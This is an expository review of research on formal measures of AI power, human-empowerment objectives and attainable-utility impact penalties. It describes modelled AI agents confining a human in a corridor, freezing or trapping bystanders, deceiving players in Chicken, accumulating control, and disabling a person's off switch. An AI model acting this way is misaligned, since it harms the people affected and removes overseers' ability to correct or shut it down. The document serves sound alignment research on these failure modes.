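Suppose both agents look only one step ahead and the human can choose between two cells. If the AI is stuck, the human takes the better of two random rewards and scores 2/3. If the AI can also move to either of two cells, each of the human's choices leads to one of two joint states, and the human can do no better than pick the cell with the higher average reward. Averages vary less than single draws, so the human's score falls to 37/60, about 0.617. The AI's score rises from 1/2 to 2/3. Because the human's policy is held fixed, the AI knows where the human will go and takes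 the better of its own two options.

This produces a negative correlation without any rivalry between the two. The AI's goal is unrelated to the human's, so its choice is random with respect to the human's rewards. The human is worse off because it can't predict the AI's move, and a machine that moved by coin toss would leave it just as badly off.

The result also depends on what the goals are about. If each agent's goals concerned only its own cell, its score would depend only on its own position. On grids where the agents can overlap, the joint states include every combination of positions once, so the correlation between the two scores would be exactly zero. On these grids, the "default" in misalignment-by-default therefore comes from the decision to give each agent preferences about where the other stands.

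### The corridor

The two-agent maze has 31 × 31 = 961 joint states. Harris and Suo compare two of them at γ = 0.1, with the human in the same cell in both. The human's power is 0.680 when the AI is in a corridor and 0.653 when the AI is at a junction. It is highest when the human is at a junction and the AI is at a dead end.

They then added a rule that the agents can't occupy the same cell, which leaves 31 × 30 = 930 joint states. In the state with the AI in the corridor, the two agents are next to each other, so the AI now blocks one of the human's moves. The human's score there drops from 0.680 to 0.640. In the other state the score barely changes, from 0.653 to 0.651, so the ranking of the two states reverses.

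The rule has opposite effects on patient and impatient agents, as the correlations between the two scores show:

| Agents | Can share a cell | Can't share a cell |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sighted, γ = 0.1 | −0.54 | −0.45 |
| Far-sighted, γ = 0.99 | −0.32 | −0.45 |

Two short-sighted agents both lose options when they stand next to each other, so they share an interest in staying apart. This makes the correlation less negative.

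For far-sighted agents, the change comes mostly from a dead-end corridor at the upper right of the maze. The human's score is low when it is in the corridor and the AI is near enough to block the way out, and the AI's score is highest in exactly those states. Harris and Suo were surprised that this pattern appeared rather suddenly, somewhere above γ = 0.9.

This is the clearest case in their results of power-over, the ability to constrain someone else. The AI's score reflects this ability because the AI's goals include preferences about where the human is, and an agent that can hold the human in place has more joint states to choose from. If its goals concerned only its own cell, the AI would gain little by trapping the human, though the human would be just as stuck. So POWER reflects control over people when the assumed goals make that control useful. An AI that locked somebody in by accident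 and without benefit would lower the human's score without raising its own.

The method makes the AI dominate in all of these experiments, because the human learns beside an AI that moves at random and never gets to learn again. This may suit a distant future with very fast AI systems, but it doesn't describe people who notice that something is blocking the corridor and adapt. In early tests, the human usually became easier to exploit when the untrained AI followed a fixed routine instead of moving at random. All the rewards are uniform and independent, though Harris and Suo think real rewards are sparser and often follow a power law, in which a few outcomes matter far more than the rest.

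The researchers ran hundreds of experiments and published a handful, and they describe their conclusions as grounded in "anecdotal examples rather than in a systematic investigation". The corridor example proves that a patient agent with no hostile goal can gain from being able to confine another agent, but how often this happens outside that one maze is still unknown.

### Chess between beginners

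Jacob Stavrianos and Alexander Turner had already approached the same problem differently in *Generalizing POWER to multi-agent games* (posted as midco and TurnTrout, 2021). They considered games in which all players move once, at the same time. Each player has a goal drawn at random from a distribution that all the players know. A player's POWER is the reward they could expect, averaged over their possible goals, if they chose the best action for each goal while everyone else's strategy stayed the same.

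Their theorem covers *constant-sum* games, in which the players' rewards always add up to the same total. The sum of the players' POWERs is at least that total, and equals it only when the players are at a Nash equilibrium.

In matching pennies, for example, two players each show a coin. The first wins 1 if the coins match, the second wins 1 if they don't, and the loser gets −1, so the rewards always add up to 0. Suppose both show heads 75% of the time. The first player could expect 0.75 − 0.25 = 0.5 by always showing heads, and the second could expect the same by always showing tails. Each therefore has a POWER of 0.5, and the total is 1.

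Now the second player switches to showing heads and tails equally often. The first player can no longer exploit anything, so that player's POWER drops to 0. The second player's POWER is still 0.5, because the first player still favors one side of the coin. The first player has lost power without the second gaining any. The total reaches 0 only when the first player also switches to equal chances.

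Stavrianos makes the same point with chess. If two beginners play each other, each has the power to win, because a perfect player in either seat would beat the other beginner, but they can't both win. As players improve, they leave each other fewer mistakes to exploit, and their total power shrinks towards the fixed amount there is to share. Turner had expected the total to stay constant however people played, and was surprised that it didn't.

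Daniel Kokotajlo, commenting on the post, disliked the implication that players collectively have more power the worse they all play, and suggested measuring "useful power", a player's share of the total. Turner replied that the ordinary intuition is wrong here and that exploitable opponents do give you more power. Turner seems right about each player separately. But each player's POWER assumes that this player changes strategy while the others keep theirs. These assumptions can't all hold at once, so it is better not to read the sum as the group's total power.

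Stavrianos and Turner draw a broader principle from this, which they call power-scarcity: in games with several players, one player's gain in power tends to come at another's expense. They proved it only for constant-sum games. In their follow-up post, *game theoretic alignment in terms of attainable utility*, they place constant-sum games at one end of a range. At the other end are games in which all players receive the same reward, where power doesn't seem to be scarce.

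In the first post they suspected that players with identical rewards would each have as much POWER as if the others did exactly what they wanted. This also requires some coordination between the players. Suppose two friends want to meet and each picks one of two cafés by tossing a coin. Whichever café one friend goes to, the other is there half the time, so each has a POWER of 0.5, though each could have 1 if they coordinated.

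### Throwing away the steering wheel

A commenter on the grid experiments raised a different problem. Fred is buying a used car, and he and the seller would both accept any price between $5,000 and $10,000. Fred publicly commits to paying no more than $5,000, in a way the seller can check. The seller's best response is to take the $5,000. Fred now has fewer options, because he has given up every higher price, but most people would say he has gained power over the deal.

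In Stavrianos and Turner's definition, a player can never gain by giving up actions while the others' strategies stay fixed, because the best option in a smaller set is never better than the best in the full set. All of Fred's gain from his commitment therefore comes from a change in the seller's behaviour. Suppose the seller would hold out for $7,500 without the commitment. Fred would pay that and be $2,500 better off than if he paid his limit of $10,000. With the commitment, he is $5,000 better off if the seller gives in, but he gets no car and gains nothing if the seller never heard about it and still holds out. Whether the commitment gives Fred power depends on the seller's response, which the definition holds fixed.

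Turner raised a similar case, the game of Chicken, in which two drivers speed towards each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver can make the other swerve by convincing him that he will tear off his own steering wheel. Turner called this "an intriguing problem, but out of scope", since the aim was to understand competition over resources.

A state-based model can account for a commitment if the state includes it. In Harris and Suo's method, the human trains beside an AI that acts at random. If that AI sometimes lost its steering wheel, the human would learn to swerve whenever the wheel was gone. The AI trained afterwards could then throw its wheel away, and the state without a wheel could score higher than the state with one. The objection therefore defeats any measure that only counts an agent's options, but it is weaker against a score that includes how others respond. The modeller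 must still get those responses right, and the human's frozen policy is a crude guess at how a threatened person would act.

The corridor is a related case, since the AI has to stand at the entrance to keep the human in and so loses its own freedom of movement. In their reply to the commenter, the researchers said that the AI in the maze would rather keep its own options than confine the human, but that it values being able to confine the human.

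### When one agent's gain is another's loss

Suppose three friends order dinner. If each orders a separate pizza from a list of ten and cares only about their own, each can have their favorite. In Tarsney's terms, all three have absolute power over their own dinners at once. With uniform rewards, each friend scores 10/11, or about 0.91, and nobody could raise that score by controlling someone else's order. If they have to share one pizza and one friend picks it, that friend still scores 0.91 and the other two drop to 0.5.

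The scores change if each friend cares about all three orders. Suppose each has a random, independent preference over all 1,000 combinations of three pizzas. Each can still choose only one pizza, and the other two orders might be anything, so each friend's score falls to about 0.54. A friend who could dictate all three orders would score 0.999, so each now has much to gain from taking over the others' choices, even though the menu and the number of pizzas haven't changed.

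Power becomes scarce when agents need something they can't both have, such as the shared pizza or the way out of the corridor, or when their goals depend on what the others do. Similar goals reduce the conflict, but patience can increase it. In the maze, the AI valued the blocking position only when it looked far enough ahead. An AI can also shift power between people without seeking power for itself. *When Empowerment Disempowers* (2025) reports that, in simulated grids with several people, an assistant trained to increase one person's influence over the environment can significantly reduce another's.

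A correlation between the two scores can't show whether an AI has taken power from people, because it measures how the scores vary together across states and ignores how high they are. The correlation would still be −0.54 if the AI's arrival raised the human's score by 0.1 in every state of the maze, or lowered it by 0.1 in every state. Measuring a loss of power requires comparing people's scores with what they would have been without the AI. A further comparison with their scores alongside a machine that moves at random would separate the harm done by the AI's pursuit of its goals from the harm done by having anything unpredictable in the maze.

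## Assistants rewarded for increasing human power

Harris and Suo scored the human's power to see how the AI affected it. Other researchers propose making people's scores the AI's objective, so that the AI does well only when the people around it can do more. The blog post *Empowerment is (almost) All We Need* describes an AI that optimises only for other people's power, and so would help them gain knowledge, wealth, health and influence.

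Heitzig and Potham (2025) worked out such an objective in detail in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*. Their AI system, the robot, has a model of the world, a set of goals that people might have, and a model of how a person with each goal would act. It gets no reward for completing tasks. It does not try to work out what people want, because preferences change and are hard to infer from behaviour.

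### Counting what one person can do

A goal here is a set of states, and a person either reaches it or doesn't. For each goal, the robot estimates the probability that the person would reach it if they had it. Probabilities can't go above 1, so no goal can swamp the others by having rewards ten times as large, as happened with the wheel. The robot squares the probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm to base 2:

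power = log₂ of the sum, over all goals, of (probability of reaching the goal)²

Power here is measured in bits. One bit is a free choice between two outcomes, and two bits is a free choice among four. Suppose a house has four rooms and each possible goal is to end up in one of them.

| Situation | Chance of reaching the room they want | Sum of squares | Power in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Walks freely | 1 | 4 | 2 |
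| Walks freely but goes wrong one time in ten | 0.9 | 3.24 | 1.70 |
| Locked in one room | 1 for that room, 0 for the rest | 1 | 0 |
| A lift drops them in a random room for good | 0.25 | 0.25 | −2 |

POWER with uniform rewards gives the last two people the same score, 1/2. This measure gives the prisoner a higher score, because squaring penalises goals that a person reaches only by luck. Without the square, both would score 0. The sum of squares is an effective number of goals, and the logarithm converts it to bits.

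### People who press the wrong button

POWER is calculated for an agent that plays perfectly, but Heitzig and Potham's robot uses a model of people who make mistakes. In this model, a person acts partly from habit and partly by comparing options, and is more likely to choose a better option but not certain to. The person also has expectations about others, such as that they will drive on the usual side of the road, and expects the robot to do the worst thing it hasn't ruled out. Heitzig and Potham don't claim that this last assumption is realistic, but include it because it gives the robot a reason to make promises.

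For example, suppose a person wants either task A or task B, and the robot has two buttons. If the buttons have no labels, the person can only guess, so each goal has a 1/2 probability of being achieved and the person's power is −1 bit. If the robot simply does task A without asking, the power is 0 bits. If the robot labels the buttons and commits to following the labels, a person who never makes mistakes has 1 bit. The robot therefore labels the buttons only if it thinks the person will press the right one more than about 71% of the time. Below that, the squared probabilities sum to less than 1, and the robot does better by choosing the task itself. People the robot considers incompetent would then lose their choice, which is a worrying result for a measure of human power.

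The person's reliability in choosing also limits how many options the robot offers. If each option serves a different goal, the highest-scoring number of options is about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1), where β measures how reliably the person picks the right option and ζ is the exponent in the formula, here 2. At β = 3, the person picks correctly between two options 95% of the time, but that menu scores only 0.86 bits. The highest-scoring menu has about 19 options and scores 2.40 bits, though the person gets what they want from it only 53% of the time. Most people would probably want a shorter menu. Raising the exponent to 3 would cut the menu to about ten options and raise the success rate to about 70%, so ζ, which looks like a technical parameter, determines how much reliability is given up for variety.

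The robot also has a reason to check orders. Suppose a person makes a mistake 10% of the time, both when giving an order and when confirming it, and has a discount factor of 0.99. The 2025 paper finds that the robot should ask for confirmation twice, while *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (Heitzig and Potham, 2026) finds that it should ask once. The 2025 calculation discounts for delay only when the person has to start again, and the 2026 calculation also discounts for the first attempt. With that correction, the discounted chance of getting the right task is 0.891 with no questions, 0.964 with one and 0.958 with two.

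Both papers argue that the robot will eventually obey, because otherwise the person would never have had the choice. This argument requires the robot's promises to be binding. Once the person has given the order, the power they had from being able to give it is in the past, and a robot that looks only at future power may have no reason to prefer the task they asked for. In the worked examples, a robot that has made a promise can only keep it. A real system would need some other reason to keep its promises, such as the effect on what people expect from it later.

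### Adding people together

Heitzig and Potham score a group's power as minus the sum of 1/N, where N is each person's effective number of goals. A person with N = 100 contributes −0.01, one with N = 2 contributes −0.5, and one with N = 1 contributes −1. Increasing a person's N therefore raises the score most when that person's N is low. A further exponent, 1.1 in their simulation, discourages the robot from giving people a lot of power at one time and little at another.

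The formula discourages taking away a person's last choice between two things. If one person drops from two options to one, the group's total falls by 0.5. Another person who started with two options would need infinitely many to raise the total by 0.5, so with any finite number of options their gain doesn't make up for the loss.

But gains to two other people can make up for it. If three people have two options each, the group scores −1.5. If the robot reduces one of them to a single option and raises the other two to five, the group scores −1.4, so the robot prefers to do it. The 2026 paper gives a general rule. If we raise 1/N to a power ξ before adding, the loss of one person's last choice outweighs any gains to up to 2^ξ − 1 others who started with two options. With ξ = 1, as in the simulation, that is one other person. Protecting someone against the gains of a million others would take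 a ξ of about 20, and the score would then depend almost entirely on the worst-off. Heitzig and Potham concede that their aversion to inequality may look extreme, and defend it with the idea of minimal individual rights, a small set of choices that nobody may take from a person. That idea supports a high ξ, but the value they used in the simulation gives only weak protection.

A robot averse to unequal power doesn't always divide resources equally. It splits money evenly if a person's bits of power rise in proportion to their money, but in one example where power rises with the square of the money, it gives everything to one person.

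The formula also gives odd results when the number of people can change. Each person adds a negative term, however powerful they are, so any new person counts as a loss. A death counts as a gain if the dead drop out of the sum, and as a loss if they stay in it with a single option. Heitzig and Potham expect problems with population ethics and with deciding who counts as human, and say that other approaches face them too. That is fair, but a designer would have to decide how to treat births and deaths before using the formula on any group whose membership changes.

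### A key, a door and one person

Heitzig and Potham tested the robot in a small grid with one person in it. A locked door stood between the person and the square they wanted to reach. The robot didn't know which square that was, and treated every open square as a possible goal. It first learned how a person with each possible goal would move, then learned its own policy, with a reward based only on the person's power.

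In all five training runs, the robot fetched the key, unlocked the door and then moved out of the way. The last step matters because a robot standing in the doorway would still have blocked the person. But the experiment has only one person, so it doesn't test the rule for combining different people's power, and unlocking the door makes no one worse off.

### The box in the hallway

Most places where people need help contain more than one person. In the conference abstract *When Empowerment Disempowers in Multi-Agent Assistance*, Yang, Cakmak and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) start from caregiving, where the aim is often to make someone more independent and a carer or relative is usually around too. In the full paper, *When Empowerment Disempowers*, they trained assistants in small grids with a user, whom the assistant was supposed to help, and a bystander. Each person earned a reward for reaching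 a star, in some grids after touching a key. The two weren't competing, since both could stand on the star at once and their rewards were independent. But they couldn't walk through each other, and only the assistant could move the boxes in their way.

The researchers scored the user's freedom in four ways, none of which involves a goal. One score was an estimate of empowerment, which measures how much information the user's actions carry about where the user ends up. The others were the spread of the user's possible final positions, the number of positions the user could reach, and how unpredictable the final position was.

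In the first grid, the assistant could push and pull boxes. It freed the user by pushing a box into a hallway. This trapped the bystander, and the assistant never pulled the box back. Stepping aside without touching the box would have helped the user just as much. In the second grid, the assistant could only push boxes. It helped the user less but harmed the bystander about as much. In the third grid, it had no body and could move any box.

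In the fourth grid, the assistant could also freeze the bystander for four steps. It did this more often as training went on, although it received no reward for doing so. Freezing probably made the user's movements more effective, because a frozen bystander can't wander into the user's path.

In all four grids, the bystander had less control with a trained assistant than with one that had a random objective, whichever of the four scores the trained assistant used.

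They then made 110 versions of the first grid by moving the keys and stars. The assistant that maximised empowerment disempowered the bystander in 106 of them. In the other four, the star was in the hallway and the assistant couldn't block it. The result shows that the harm doesn't depend on the two people wanting the same thing. But all 110 versions have the same walls, boxes and starting positions, so the result is weak evidence of how often this would happen in a real house. The researchers designed the layouts by hand, with a bottleneck and the user trapped in a corner at the start, and acknowledge that the effect needs some kind of bottleneck.

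### Sharing the reward, and its cost

One remedy is to reward the assistant for the sum of both people's empowerment. The researchers tried this in the 106 layouts where the bystander had lost empowerment, and it worked better than they expected. The bystander's empowerment rose in 52% of those layouts and didn't change significantly in the rest.

The user earned significantly less reward than with an assistant devoted to them alone, while the bystander earned more. Since the researchers define good assistance as helping the user, they doubt that the combined objective is the right one. They also suggest that an assistant that protects bystanders, even if this leaves its user somewhat worse off, may fit society's values better. Someone buying a care robot for a parent might accept that trade-off but would want to know about it. The method may also be hard to use in a crowd, because the assistant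 has to know what every bystander can do.

Adding up two people's bits can lead to a different choice from Heitzig and Potham's rule. Suppose both people have four options, and some action would give the user 32 and leave the bystander with one. The total rises from 4 bits to 5, so an assistant that adds up bits takes the action. Under Heitzig and Potham's rule the group's score falls from −0.5 to about −1.03, so their robot refuses. But their rule's aversion to inequality favours whoever is worst off, which in these grids is the user, so it doesn't guarantee that a bystander keeps the options they have. If an action raised a trapped user from one option to eight and cut the bystander from 16 to two, the group's score would rise from −1.06 to −0.63, and the robot would take that action unless it found a harmless one, such as stepping aside.

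### When protecting power means overruling people

The choice of possible goals matters as much as the choice of people. Because the formula adds up goals instead of averaging over them, splitting one goal into many raises the score. Suppose the robot could give someone either a kitchen where they can cook ten dishes or a machine that mixes a thousand shades of paint. If each dish and each shade counted as a goal, the kitchen would score 3.3 bits and the machine 10. Heitzig and Potham recognise that goals with many variations distort the score. They suggest making every state a possible goal, so that nobody has to list the goals. But that only moves the problem to the choice of states, as Dreamland showed.

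The robot may also restrict people to preserve their future power. In one example in the 2025 paper, it can give a person a pill that causes a permanent coma. Having this extra option adds a little to the person's power. But if the person can reach 100 goals while awake and the robot's discount rate is 0.99, the robot hands over the pill only if the chance of the person taking it is below about one in a million per step. Few people would object to withholding the pill, but the same reasoning applies to any choice that permanently closes off others, such as having children or entering a monastery.

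The robot applies similar reasoning to its own off switch. Suppose a person can reach 100 goals with the robot's help, and has a 1% chance per step of pressing a pause button and the same chance of pressing a button that destroys the robot. In most cases the robot keeps the pause button working and disables the other one. If the person could reach only about one goal without the robot, it disables both. When the chance of destruction is 0.1%, it leaves both working, but only if the person could still reach about 92 goals alone. The more someone depends on the robot, the more reason it has to stop them from turning it off. Like Omohundro's chess robot, it would resist being turned off, but for the sake of human power rather than chess.

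The robot's own power can also grow, because the objective doesn't count it. In another example, the robot opens boxes of switches, most of which have labels that only it can read. It gives the person the switches they can use, keeps the rest because handing them over would waste time, and ends up controlling more of the world than the person does. The robot may also deceive people. In a game like Chicken, it can make each of two players believe that the other will be aggressive, so that both give way and each reaches their goal with a probability of 3/4. The objective's rule for combining people's power scores this outcome higher than the one with correct beliefs, in which one player would succeed for certain and the other only a third of the time.

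Heitzig and Potham raise all of these cases. They reply that the robot does such things only when they increase total human power, so it isn't clear that they are undesirable. This reply is least convincing for the off switch, because people most need one when the robot's estimate of its own usefulness is wrong. As remedies, Heitzig and Potham propose penalising the robot when people's beliefs about one another drift away from its predictions, or having it plan as if it might one day break down or turn against people, so that nobody depends on it too much. They also call for independent researchers to try to break the approach.

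Another difficulty is that people often want help with one particular thing, even if it leaves them with fewer options, as when someone spends money on a holiday. Heitzig and Potham suggest a compromise in which the robot gradually learns which goals a person is likely to have and gives those more weight. This would make the robot more useful, but it would bring back the risk of misreading people, which the proposal was meant to avoid.

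They also suggest using human power as a limit on what the robot may do while it helps someone with an ordinary request. The robot could take an action only if people's expected long-term power would be at least as high as if today's level continued forever. It could then help to book the holiday without being rewarded for the person keeping their money. But the limit applies to the group's total power, so it would still allow a bystander to lose power if others gained enough. It might also rule out every available action when people are losing power for reasons the robot can't prevent.

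## Agents penalised for changing what they could achieve

Heitzig and Potham's robot has to work out what people can do, but an older method needs no model of people because it limits how much an AI agent may change what the agent itself could do. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed it in *Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (2019) to protect against badly written reward functions. Designers can correct a reward function after they see the agent misbehave, but that won't repair an expensive machine that a factory robot has already smashed.

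Smashing the machine also makes many other goals harder to achieve, because the machine could have made many kinds of product. Turner and colleagues therefore argued that an agent that stays able to pursue many arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the right one, even if nobody has told it which goal that is. On AXRP, Turner said the aim was an agent that could succeed without knowing the true human goal.

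### The penalty

The designers give the agent its task reward R and a set of *auxiliary reward functions*, which are other goals that it never has to pursue. For each auxiliary goal i, Q_i(s, a) is that goal's optimal value if the agent starts by taking action a in state s. Turner and colleagues call this the goal's attainable utility, hence the name *attainable utility preservation*, or AUP. With ∅ standing for doing nothing, the agent trains on this reward:

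R_AUP(s, a) = R(s, a) − λ × PENALTY(s, a) / SCALE(s)

PENALTY(s, a) = sum over i of |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)|

SCALE(s) = sum over i of Q_i(s, ∅)

The number λ (lambda) sets how cautious the agent is. Dividing by SCALE means multiplying every auxiliary reward by ten changes nothing. A single goal with much larger rewards than the others would still dominate the sum, as it does with POWER.

Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 for reaching the far side of a room. A crate blocks the direct route, and if the robot pushes it into the corner, nobody can get it out again. There are three auxiliary goals, λ is 0.67, and the attainable values are as follows:

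| Action | Goal 1 | Goal 2 | Goal 3 | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Do nothing | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Push the crate | 120 | 201 | 185 | 80 + 1 + 15 = 96 |
| Step around it | 199 | 201 | 199 | 1 + 1 + 1 = 3 |

SCALE is 600. Pushing the crate earns no task reward yet, so the robot gets 0 − 0.67 × 96/600, or about −0.107. Stepping around it reduces the reward by about 0.003. With γ at 0.996, the penalty and delay from each extra step together reduce the return by less than 0.01, so a short detour loses much less than pushing.

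The agent can also be penalised for finishing its task. In the paper's experiments, an episode ends when the agent reaches its goal, and every auxiliary value then drops to zero. The penalty therefore equals SCALE, so the agent earns 1 − λ, here 0.33. If λ is above 1, the agent never finishes.

### Why gains count too

Penalising losses stops the agent from destroying things that the right goal might need, and gives it a reason not to switch itself off. The reason for penalising gains in capability is less obvious, since a gain might help with the right goal too.

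Turner and colleagues use the example of an off switch to explain why gains should be penalised as well as losses. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, an agent that hides in the factory raises its attainable value for almost every goal, and a penalty on losses alone would not penalise hiding. *Towards a New Impact Measure*, an early blog post on the method, similarly divides the actions that commit an agent to something into those that reduce what is attainable compared with doing nothing and the instrumentally convergent ones, which increase it.

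The formula can miss such a gain if the agent could also make it one step later. Suppose the only auxiliary goal gives a reward of 1 for every step the agent is on, and the agent will shut down unless it disables the switch within two steps. With γ at 0.996, disabling the switch now gives an attainable value of 250. Doing nothing now leaves one more chance to disable it, which Turner and colleagues value at 249. The penalty is therefore only 1, even though disabling the switch lets the agent run for ever instead of shutting down. Turner and colleagues propose simulating several steps ahead, which requires a model of the environment. The agent then compares disabling the switch and doing nothing afterwards with doing nothing throughout, and the difference becomes about 250.

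Unlike a change in POWER, the penalty adds up absolute changes, so gains for some goals don't cancel losses for others. In the two-room example, suppose doing nothing puts the agent in the off state and some action takes it into the right room. POWER rises by 1/6, from 1/2 to 2/3, but the best reward per step for a single random goal changes by 1/3 on average, because losses for goals that the off state serves better also count. Now suppose doing nothing leads to one dead end and acting leads to another. POWER is 1/2 in both, but the average change for a random goal is again 1/3. Because the penalty measures impact in general, not only gains in power, it is on average as large for swapping one dead end for another as for escaping shutdown.

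### Five small grids

Turner and colleagues tested the method in five *gridworlds*, small worlds of square cells in which an agent can move in four directions or do nothing. Each one tempts the agent into a different side effect:

- **Crate:** the direct route pushes a crate into a corner for good.
- **Person:** the direct route bumps into someone who is pacing back and forth.
- **Off switch:** the episode ends unless the agent disables the switch within two steps.
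- **Vase:** the agent earns its reward by rescuing a vase from a conveyor belt, and could then put it back to be destroyed.
- **Pallet:** a pallet is moving towards a person, and the agent should leave it alone.

The agent earned a reward of 1 for completing its task. The researchers deducted 2 from its score for the side effect, but this deduction was not part of the agent's reward. Each trial used 30 auxiliary goals, each of which gave every state a random reward between 0 and 1. The full version of the method planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the grid. The researchers compared it with an ordinary agent, with versions that each changed one design choice, and with *relative reachability*, a 2018 method by Victoria Krakovna and colleagues that penalises an agent for making states harder to reach.

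| Agent | Crate | Person | Off switch | Vase | Pallet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full AUP | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| Ordinary agent | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP without a model | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, losses only | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP, compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP, compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
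| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

To pass the off-switch test, the agent had to let the shutdown happen and leave its task unfinished. The model-free version passed only when λ was above 1, but at those values it wouldn't finish any task that ended the episode.

The last two columns show how much the agent's behaviour depends on the *baseline*, the situation with which its action is compared. If the baseline is the starting state, the agent is penalised for changes it didn't cause, such as the moving hands of a clock, so it stopped the pallet to keep the world as it was. If the baseline is the world in which the agent had never acted, the rescued vase counts as a change at every later step, because it would have broken by then, so the agent put the vase back on the belt after collecting its reward. The full version avoids both problems by comparing each action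 with doing nothing from that moment on. This baseline ignores whatever the agent did earlier, so a robot would be penalised for breaking a vase but would have no incentive to sweep up afterwards.

Doing nothing can also be harmful. An agent driving a car at speed would score its steering against letting go of the wheel. Since nearly everything it could achieve depends on not letting go, steering would look like an enormous gain in power.

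### How many goals are enough

In the crate grid, five random auxiliary goals were enough to keep the agent from causing side effects. Turner and colleagues argue that if attainable values for different goals were unrelated, one would have to draw an enormous number of goals before finding one that resembled "don't have side effects". They conclude that the values are correlated, so an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin others.

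The two-room example suggests why a handful of auxiliary goals can be enough. When the agent escapes the off state by moving to the right room, its ability to achieve about one random goal in ten changes by less than 0.05 per step, which is too little to penalise the escape much. With five independent random goals, the average change is that small in fewer than one in 3,000 draws. But those goals give every state its own reward. If every auxiliary goal ignored the crate, adding more such goals wouldn't protect it.

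SafeLife was a harder test because it has billions of states, whereas the small grids had dozens. It is a video game based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die according to how many living neighbours they have. Carroll Wainwright and Peter Eckersley introduced the game in *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) and wrote that methods like AUP needed more research before anyone could use them in large, changing environments. Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli then tested AUP in SafeLife with a single auxiliary goal in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (2020).

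The agent sees a 25-by-25-cell window and can create or destroy living cells next to it. It is rewarded for building grey patterns or removing red cells. It also passes fragile green patterns that don't affect its reward, and it can disrupt moving patterns just by coming near. The researchers measured side effects by how far the green cells ended up from where they would have been without the agent.

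The auxiliary goal was generated automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps, and the researchers trained a neural network to compress what the agent saw into a single number, which served as the auxiliary reward. A second network learned over a million steps how much of this reward the agent could attain from each situation. The agent then trained on its task with the penalty for 3.9 million steps, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1.

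The table compares it with an agent that trained with the same algorithm, PPO, but without the penalty.

| Task | Task reward | Side effects, relative to PPO |
|---|---|---|
| Build patterns, easy version | higher | 28% |
| Remove red cells | about the same | about 75% |
| Build patterns among more green cells | lower | 63% |
| Build patterns while yellow cells appear at random | 111% of PPO's | 39% |

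An agent penalised for every difference from the starting state caused fewer side effects than AUP in the second and third tasks, but it received less reward. In the fourth task, where the world changes by itself, it usually received none.

These are good results for one goal that nobody designed, but the method was sensitive to the setup. In a separate set of runs on the easy building task, side effects were just over half of PPO's, not 28%, and the results varied with the random choice of levels. When the researchers let λ rise well above 0.5, the agent stopped moving. A cruder auxiliary goal, a random weighting of the pixels, helped on the fourth task but did little on the others. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, the opposite of what happened in the small grids, and Turner and colleagues couldn't explain why. They also suspected that the penalty helped the agent learn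 its task, since it learned faster than PPO once the penalty began. If so, some of the benefit did not come from preserving options.

The SafeLife experiments show that the method can reduce damage in a large environment, but not that it would keep an agent there from resisting shutdown. SafeLife has no off switch, and its agent used the simple one-step comparison, which had failed the off-switch test in the small grids.

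### Learning the goal later

*Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli, 2022) models the problem that the penalty solves. The agent starts out not knowing its true goal, and a person reveals it at a random later time. The agent's best plan balances the reward it expects while waiting against its POWER when it learns the goal. A taxi driver without a passenger does something similar by waiting near many likely customers.

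So in this model the agent should seek POWER, while AUP penalises it for gains. Seeking POWER makes sense in the model because nothing the agent does can stop the person from revealing the goal. Turner and colleagues point out that a real agent with more power might prevent the correction, or go so far away that people couldn't easily reach it. The case for penalising gains is based on this danger, which the model leaves out.

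They tested AUP by this standard in the crate and person grids, with 1,000 random goals not seen in training. Each agent switched to the new goal at step 10. AUP beat the ordinary agent on 78% of the goals in the crate grid but on only 49% in the person grid, and the researchers weren't sure why. In both grids, AUP did much better than the ordinary agent when the true goal was to finish the task without the side effect, and only slightly worse when the true goal was the exact opposite.

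They also tried the formula without the absolute value, which penalises the agent for raising its average attainable value and is closer to a penalty on POWER. The agent behaved exactly as before in both grids. This is surprising because the formula, as printed, rewards the agent for losing options, and pushing the crate into the corner should remove some. They concluded that choosing the baseline and deciding whether to count gains, losses or both "remains more of an art than a science".

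### Whose options the penalty protects

AUP counts only what the agent itself could attain. In the person grid, the agent avoids bumping into the pacing human for the same reason it avoids pushing the crate: the collision changes which states it can reach. As in Harris and Suo's maze, this depends on goals that cover more than the agent's own position. An agent could also create a helper whose power the penalty might miss. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (2026), a paper on training AI systems to care for others, also notes that AUP protects the agent's own futures. The paper's method first limits harm to the recipient, then lets the agent pursue its objective within that limit.

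In the introduction to his thesis, Turner describes AUP as a way to reduce an agent's impact and says he has no approach that reliably prevents AI agents from seeking power. Later researchers have mostly kept the penalty's form and changed its inputs.

Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, makes low impact one of five objectives for an agent that should accept correction. It ranks below deferring to people, keeping the off switch usable and telling the truth, but above the task. The agent can't see the whole state, so it works from its beliefs. One auxiliary function can be whether the off switch works, so that the penalty protects people's ability to shut the agent down. Any agent it creates must inherit the same five objectives. In the one-step version, however, the penalty compares the expected values of the auxiliary functions just before and just after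 an action, and no longer measures what the agent could attain later. Nayebi lists open problems, including how to extend the impact signal from short chats to agents that work for hours.

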